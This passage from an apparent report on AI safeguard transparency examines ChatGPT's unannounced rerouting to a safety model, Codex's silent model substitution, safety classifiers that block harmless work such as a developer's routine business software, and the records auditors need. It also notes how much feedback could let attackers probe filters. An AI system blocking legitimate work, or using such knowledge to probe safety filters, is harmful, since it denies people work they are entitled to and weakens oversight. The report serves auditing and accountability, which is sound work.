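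The published estimate is therefore compatible with the critics' fear but doesn't confirm it. It also includes both correct detections and mistakes. If most of the affected requests came from companies building rival frontier models, Anthropic would regard the figure as a success. In its revised card, Anthropic maintains that the new, visible classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research. To test that claim, an auditor would need the block rate on harmless requests from particular groups, such as university laboratories that study how models learn.

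### When ChatGPT switches models

OpenAI announced its rerouting in advance but did not notify users of each switch. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025), the company said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they had followed safety guidelines more consistently.

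Later that month, users noticed answers from a model they had not chosen. On September 28, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had started testing the system (quoted in Willison, 2025). He described its scope as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress. The system switched models message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder reported that users otherwise got no notification. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* added that they could not turn the rerouting off.

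An auditor can't rely on asking ChatGPT whether it switched models, because people ask only when they already suspect a switch. ChatGPT also chooses a model for each message, so the question may go to a different model from the one that wrote the suspicious answer.

The technical data behind the chat provides better evidence. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), a user examined 48 exchanges and found replies from an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". The selected model answered a plain request to distil the previous reply, but the safety model answered a similar request that began "That's amazing, Nexus", using the user's name for the chatbot.

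This suggests that the router reacted to affection as well as distress, but one pair of requests isn't enough to be sure. Lex took both requests from existing chats, so the earlier messages may have differed, and the second request added both praise and a name. All 48 exchanges also involved the same unusual persona. The model names are good evidence that ChatGPT switched models, but the sample is too narrow for estimating how often it did so for harmless messages in general.

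A discreet notice, such as a small model name under each reply, is a reasonable way to disclose the switch, because a banner announcing that a safety system has taken over might alarm someone in distress. Neither that risk nor the chance that the substitute gives the person a better answer justifies leaving the switch out of the user's records.

OpenAI soon changed where it sent these conversations. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update on October 3 made GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, as good as the reasoning model at handling them. OpenAI began sending them to GPT-5 Instant whenever the user had selected automatic routing or a non-reasoning model. An auditor who tested distressed messages in late September and again in mid-October could have been comparing two models without knowing it.

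A similar problem arose in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that new classifiers might affect developers doing security work. On February 12, a subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different. He reported in the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) that he had turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 answering instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. A user in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on OpenAI's developer forum quoted an apparent promise from OpenAI to add notices. By the end of April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described both a visible notice and a model name in the API logs.

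An account's history can also affect how its requests are handled. Vaughan explains that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute every request from an account. In a June help page, OpenAI described a different measure for two GPT-5.6 models. A burst of risky-looking requests could lead to extra checks on everything the account sent, whatever the subject. Activity in Codex could affect ChatGPT too. Testing a product can therefore change how it behaves. Auditors should send ordinary prompts before sensitive ones, then repeat some of the ordinary prompts at the end to see whether they are handled differently.

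Some unannounced changes have nothing to do with safety filters. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers. It mistakenly did the same to the "Extended" setting, which people choose when they want more careful work. The release notes record this under February 4, the day OpenAI reversed the mistake. Anyone who tested the Extended setting during those 25 days was measuring a weaker product than its label suggested. The entry came late, but its exact dates let researchers work out which results to repeat.

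### What a developer should record and publish

Much of what an auditor needs already exists for some products. The table lists six kinds of record, with examples from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Record | Examples that exist | What an auditor would still want |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answered | Notices in Claude's apps and in Codex; model names in API responses | A label on every ChatGPT reply, so that nobody has to ask |
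| Layer that acted | A field in Anthropic's API that separates classifier blocks from the model's own refusals | The same for altered prompts and steering |
| Reason code | "bio" and "cyber" at Anthropic; "cyber_policy" at OpenAI | The request and the rule that triggered it |
| Dated changes | OpenAI's release notes; the changelog in Anthropic's system card | The old wording, and changes to thresholds |
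| Error rates | Anthropic's reported cuts of 85% in biology and 60% in cybersecurity | The rates that remain, by subject, profession, dialect and country |
| Route of appeal | OpenAI's support team, which takes disputes about repeated blocks | How many appeals succeed, and how long they take |

An appeal is hard to make without a useful reason code. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer complains that a warning didn't identify the prompt or the part of the policy it broke. He was building ordinary business software, which routinely includes logins, backups and data exports. In *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI asks people who dispute a block to supply the exact message, the model, the time and the request number. Auditors should save the same details, but these details don't tell the developer what to avoid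 next time.

Appeals matter more when one person's requests can affect everyone else's access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers the company's specialised security models on the API. If a customer's software doesn't give each end user a separate identifier, one user's suspicious activity can cause the whole organisation to lose access. With identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only that user, after warnings and a staff review. The customer can ask support to restore access before the seven-day restriction ends. If the imaginary hospital's security team built a tool on one of these models, it would want to add those identifiers before launch.

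Change logs should also cover the help pages that explain a safeguard. In the June version of its page, OpenAI promised that Codex would not silently switch models through its retry button. The shorter July version left out that promise and the explanation of account-level checks. OpenAI may only have been simplifying the page, so the omission doesn't show that its practice changed. But the July page doesn't list the edits, and anyone who hadn't saved the June version couldn't tell that something was missing. Auditors should keep dated copies of every policy they rely on.

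Developers can fairly object that detailed records help attackers. A broad category such as "cyber" reveals much less than a score or the phrase that triggered the filter, and developers can keep those details for auditors who agree to confidentiality. A developer that still believes a safeguard must be hidden could notify affected users 30 days later. An attacker who needed that feedback would get about 12 rounds of probing a year, while a researcher could still correct or repeat the affected work. A delayed notice would be useless to a nurse who is treating a patient, so this compromise suits AI development much better than medicine.

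A developer that steers a model's activations should also log the steering vector and its strength for every affected answer. It could then rerun a sample of harmless requests with steering off and publish the difference in quality. Only the developer can make that comparison for a closed model.

### What the law requires

California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, prohibits large AI developers from making misleading statements about their compliance (Fortune, 2026). That provision covers what a company tells the public and doesn't require it to label a rerouted answer, give a reason code or hear an appeal.

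Whether a developer has broken its own commitments can depend on how they are worded. In an early dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's published safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Critics would have a stronger case if a developer's framework clearly promised visible notices and the developer then hid some interventions.

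Consumer law may also apply. Lex argued, as a complainant, that silently replacing the model a subscriber selected could be a deceptive practice under Australian law, but this is not a court ruling. Some places may have stricter rules on consumer protection, medical products or AI, so an auditor has to check the rules in each country where the product is sold. It also helps to collect the developer's written promises about model choice and notices before testing starts, because a regulator can compare specific promises with the logs.
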